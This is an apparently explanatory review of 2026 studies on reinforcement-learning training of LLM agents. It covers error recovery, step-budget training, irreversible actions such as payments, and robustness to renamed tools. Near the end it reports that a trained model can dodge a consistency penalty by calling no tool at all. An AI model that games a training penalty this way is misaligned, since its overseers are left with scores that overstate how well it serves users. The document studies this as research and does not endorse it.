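A model may correct somebody else's mistake more easily than its own. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) cite benchmark evidence of this. Their own results seem to contradict those of Zhu and colleagues.

Researchers let Qwen3-8B work normally on τ²-bench and on the multi-step tasks in BFCL, a test of function calling. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then marked each error and judged whether the agent later fixed it. About 84% of runs contained an error, and the agent fixed 19% of its faulty steps. Training with Reinforce++, a method similar to GRPO, reduced the number of errors but left the share of faulty steps that the agent fixed almost unchanged.

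The two findings can both be true, because recovery rates from natural runs are measured on different errors before and after training. Suppose the base model makes 50 easy errors and fixes 30% of them, and makes 50 hard errors and fixes 10%. Its overall recovery rate is 20%. After training, it makes only 20 easy errors and fixes 40% of them, and still makes 50 hard errors but fixes 15%. Its overall rate rises only to 22%, even though it has improved on both kinds, because most of the remaining errors are hard.

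Starting both models from the same state avoids this problem and doesn't require planted errors. Zhu and colleagues also collected 191 partial BFCL runs, about half from each model, that contained a faulty tool call, and gave both models one action to correct it. The trained model succeeded in 79 cases (41.4%) and the base model in 52 (27.2%), a gap unlikely to be due to chance. This is the study's best evidence that training improved recovery, although it covers only the next action.

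Recovering from errors seems to help most when an agent recovers from all of them. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents finished the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% of runs where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably make both recovery and success more likely, so recovery doesn't explain the whole difference.

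Li and Cai tried to train agents directly to recover from mistakes. Their software finds points where similar runs diverged or where an agent went in a circle, restores the environment there, and lets the agent continue with a hint from a stronger model. If the result improves, training removes the hint and reinforces the new actions. Agents trained this way fixed a larger share of faulty steps than those trained with Reinforce++, by about 2.5 percentage points. The average benchmark score rose from 41.3% to 45.4%, but nearly half of that gain came from assigning credit to actions more finely, before the researchers added any recovery runs.

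### What the likelihoods show

Zhu and colleagues also asked how the trained model could complete more tasks without choosing better individual actions. They calculated the probability each model assigned to the recorded text of runs on Terminal-Bench.

On average, the base model assigned the trained model's actions a negative log-likelihood of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for its own. Higher values mean lower probability, and this difference corresponds to a factor of about seven in probability. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so the trained model's actions were mostly ones the base model might also have taken.

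Whole runs looked very different. The researchers added up, over all steps,

log(probability under the trained model) − log(probability under the base model)

For successful runs by the trained model, the total reached about 228, which makes the recorded text around 10⁹⁹ times more probable under the trained model than under the base model. The paper suggests that training teaches a model to chain plausible actions together reliably, and that the base model would almost never produce the whole chain.

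That doesn't follow from the numbers, because the score for single actions covers only the action, while the total for the run also includes the model's reasoning. Much of the 228 could come from a change in how the model words its reasoning. A model also tends to give its own text a higher probability than another model would, and small differences add up over thousands of tokens. Comparing runs of similar length, as the researchers did, doesn't remove this effect.

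More importantly, a run succeeds because of what it does, and many different texts can lead to the same fix. The base model may solve a task often even if it would almost never write one particular text. Repeated runs are a much better test of whether it can solve the task. In this study, the trained models kept a higher pass@k than the base model up to 128 runs, which is relevant to the dispute over whether training adds new abilities.

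### When steps are scarce

If training teaches an agent to recover, the agent needs enough steps to do it. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Zhai and colleagues' pass@(k,T) score, using eight runs per task and several interaction budgets. The table shows Qwen3-4B on the coding task, where the full budget is ten steps. The last column shows BudgetMix, which trains with a mixture of budgets.

| Share of the full budget | Base model | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
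|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| 50% | 43.5% | 48.0% | 54.3% |
| 75% | 47.3% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| 100% | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |

Ordinary training raised the score by almost 11 points with the full budget but lowered it by almost 5 with a quarter of that budget. Impossible tasks can't explain the fall, because an agent can in principle solve any of these problems with its first submission.

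The fall on the coding task is repeatable. The researchers trained two model sizes with three reinforcement-learning methods, and all six trained models scored 4.5 to 14.1 points below their base model at a quarter of the budget. Results on other tasks were less consistent. On FrozenLake, GRPO slightly lowered the score at that budget, but PPO, an older method that trains a second network to estimate progress, raised it for both model sizes.

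All these scores are pass@8, and a user who gets only one run could see the opposite result. A base model that solved every task 5% of the time would have a pass@8 of 34%, while a trained model that always solved the same 29% of tasks would have one of 29%. The trained model would score lower but be almost six times as likely to succeed in a single run. This example is invented and extreme, but training often makes a model's runs more alike, which shifts results in this direction. To show that a tight budget makes a trained agent less dependable, researchers would also have to publish pass@1 and pass^k at each budget.

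Anyone deploying an agent should still test it with the number of steps it will have in use. Training that allows ten attempts at a program gives an agent no incentive to get the first one right.

### Actions that can't be undone

Recovery is useful only if the mistake can be reversed. Suppose one agent makes a wrong payment in 5% of runs and reverses half of them, while another makes a wrong payment in 10% of runs and reverses four-fifths. The second agent leaves a wrong payment uncorrected in 2% of runs, compared with 2.5% for the first. But if payments are final, the second agent fails twice as often as the first.

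Zhu and colleagues warn about financial and database operations for this reason. Their data can't show how large the danger is, because a wrong submission in the coding task harms nobody. But an outcome reward gives the same score to a clean run and to one where the agent made mistakes and fixed them, so there is little reason to expect training on it to make agents more cautious.

An evaluator can measure this directly by saving states just before an irreversible action, such as a payment or a deletion, and sampling the next action many times from both the base and trained models. The error rate in those states is more useful than the average over all steps, most of which are only lookups. If even a low error rate is unacceptable, the scaffold should require approval before carrying out the action.

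### Varying the budget during training

BudgetMix changes ordinary training only by giving each group of runs at a task a random step budget, from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of steps. The prompt states the total and how many steps remain. A run that uses up its budget without succeeding gets a reward of 0, so under a tight budget only a run that succeeds quickly gets rewarded.

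Across four kinds of task, two model sizes and three reinforcement-learning methods, BudgetMix scored an average of 7.5 points higher than ordinary training at a quarter of the budget, 5.3 points higher at half, 4.0 at three-quarters and about 1 at the full budget. The step score stayed level or rose slightly during training. BudgetMix should also use less compute, because its average budget is 55% of the full one.

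BudgetMix trained on small budgets and ordinary training didn't, so an advantage on small budgets is no surprise. The extra practice didn't reduce performance at the full budget, which is more informative.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) independently tested the same idea. They measured the success of single runs, which avoids the problem with pass@8. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and on a text-based grid world. The budget limited steps, tokens or calls to the apps, depending on the experiment.

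Their best methods beat training on task success alone, including at budgets that didn't occur in training. With a budget of ten steps, agents trained with these methods combined about 1.9 app calls in each step, compared with about 1 for an agent trained on success alone. The step-budget gains carried over to ASTRA, a different set of personal-assistant tasks, without further training.

However, cutting runs off at the budget, as BudgetMix does, was one of the weaker of the ten methods Lamb and colleagues compared. On average, it finished 7.6 points behind the best method at each budget. Letting the agent continue past the limit and giving the run a reward of 0 reduced that gap to 3.3 points. They suggest that the agent learns from the steps it shouldn't have taken, which a cut-off removes from the training data. A developer trying BudgetMix could easily test this variation too.

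A stricter rule gave −1 for every overrun, even if the agent had solved the task. Agents generally stayed within their budgets more often under this rule than under any other method, but they finished 6.0 points behind the best method. No method made agents keep to the budget every time, so the scaffold still needs to enforce any firm limit.

### Training across equivalent tools

An agent can also become unsteady when its tools change. In one test, a shopping agent learned to use actions called "search" and "click". When researchers renamed them "find" and "press", its average reward fell from 78.9 to 5.5 out of 100. In the terms used so far, this is a failure of robustness because the input changed, but the practical effect is similar, since a request that used to succeed can fail after a software update.

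Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, report that test and propose a remedy called Cross-Interface Policy Regularization, or CIPR. It works in three steps:

1. Replace all tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01", so that the agent has to read the descriptions.
2. Make a second version of each tool list with new labels and a new order, and give every tool an inferior twin, for example one marked as deprecated.
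3. Penalise the model if it chooses differently under the two versions.

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here q(a) is the probability of choosing tool a from the original list, and p(a) is the probability of choosing its equivalent from the altered one. If the model chooses the right tool with probability 0.9 in the original list and 0.6 in the altered one, and otherwise picks the same wrong tool in both, the divergence is 0.31. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities match.

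A model could avoid this penalty by being wrong in the same way every time, so Tajdini and colleagues keep the ordinary reward for correct calls and add the penalty to the training loss.

They tested the method on 2,501 single-request BFCL tasks with 13 kinds of change that hadn't occurred in training. These included typos, misleading extra tools, and cheaper or faster equivalent tools with unfamiliar names. The table shows the percentage of correct calls on the original tasks and the average over the changed ones.

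| Training | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, changed | Qwen3.5-4B, original | Qwen3.5-4B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Neutral names and varied tool lists | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| The same, plus the penalty (CIPR) | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from the neutral names and varied lists. The penalty itself adds 1.9 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger.

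Nearly all of CIPR's gain over ordinary training comes from tasks where a tool has a cheaper or faster equivalent. On tasks with typing errors or misleading tools, CIPR was less than 1 point better. In half of the cost and speed tests, the grader marked the more expensive or slower tool as wrong even though the user never asked for the cheaper or faster one. An agent that picked the tool marked wrong might still have served the user well.

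The results on longer conversations are less encouraging. On τ²-bench, the 4-billion-parameter CIPR model's score changed least when the tools changed. But it scored 57.3 on the original retail tasks, against 66.7 for ordinary training, and it scored lower under every kind of change. A steadier score is of little use to a customer if the ordinarily trained model does better in all conditions. The samples were small, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

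The penalty applies to the choice of tool but not to details such as the amount of a refund. The model can also avoid the penalty by consistently calling no tool. Out of 30,012 trials in the cost and speed tests, the CIPR model called no tool in 388 more trials than the model with ordinary training did. The BFCL tests can't show whether CIPR improves outcome consistency, because they ran at temperature 0 and didn't measure agreement between repeated runs.

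### Larger models and longer tasks

The models trained in these studies have at most 9 billion parameters, and most of the comparisons rest on one training run per method. Larger models might already use their first few steps well. The coding results show no sign of this, since GRPO lowered the score at a quarter of the budget by 11 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 5 points for the smaller one. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

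The tasks are also short, with full budgets of 10 steps for coding and database queries, 24 for BFCL, 50 for Terminal-Bench and 70 for FrozenLake. An agent that works for several hundred steps has more time to recover, but also more chances to make a mistake it never notices.

The step score is the hardest part to extend, because few environments can provide one. On FrozenLake, rewarding the exact value of each move largely removed the weakness at tight budgets. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each action from 0 to 10, but even this strong model's ratings were not consistently good training signals, particularly on BFCL.

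Even without a step score, an evaluator can find where the gains appear by swapping models halfway through a run. Four combinations are enough: the base model throughout, the trained model throughout, the base model followed by the trained model, and the trained model followed by the base model. If training mainly improved recovery, a trained model that takes over from the base model should do nearly as well as one that ran from the start. If training mainly improved early decisions, the base model should do well when it takes over from the trained model.

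Every combination needs the same total budget and the same handover point. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) similarly compares two continuations from one error state with equal numbers of steps left. The evaluator should also hand over between two copies of the same model as a control, to check whether the handover itself disrupts the run. The test needs only a grader for the final result and an environment that can save its state, so it would work for an agent handling airline tasks as well as for one navigating a grid of ice.
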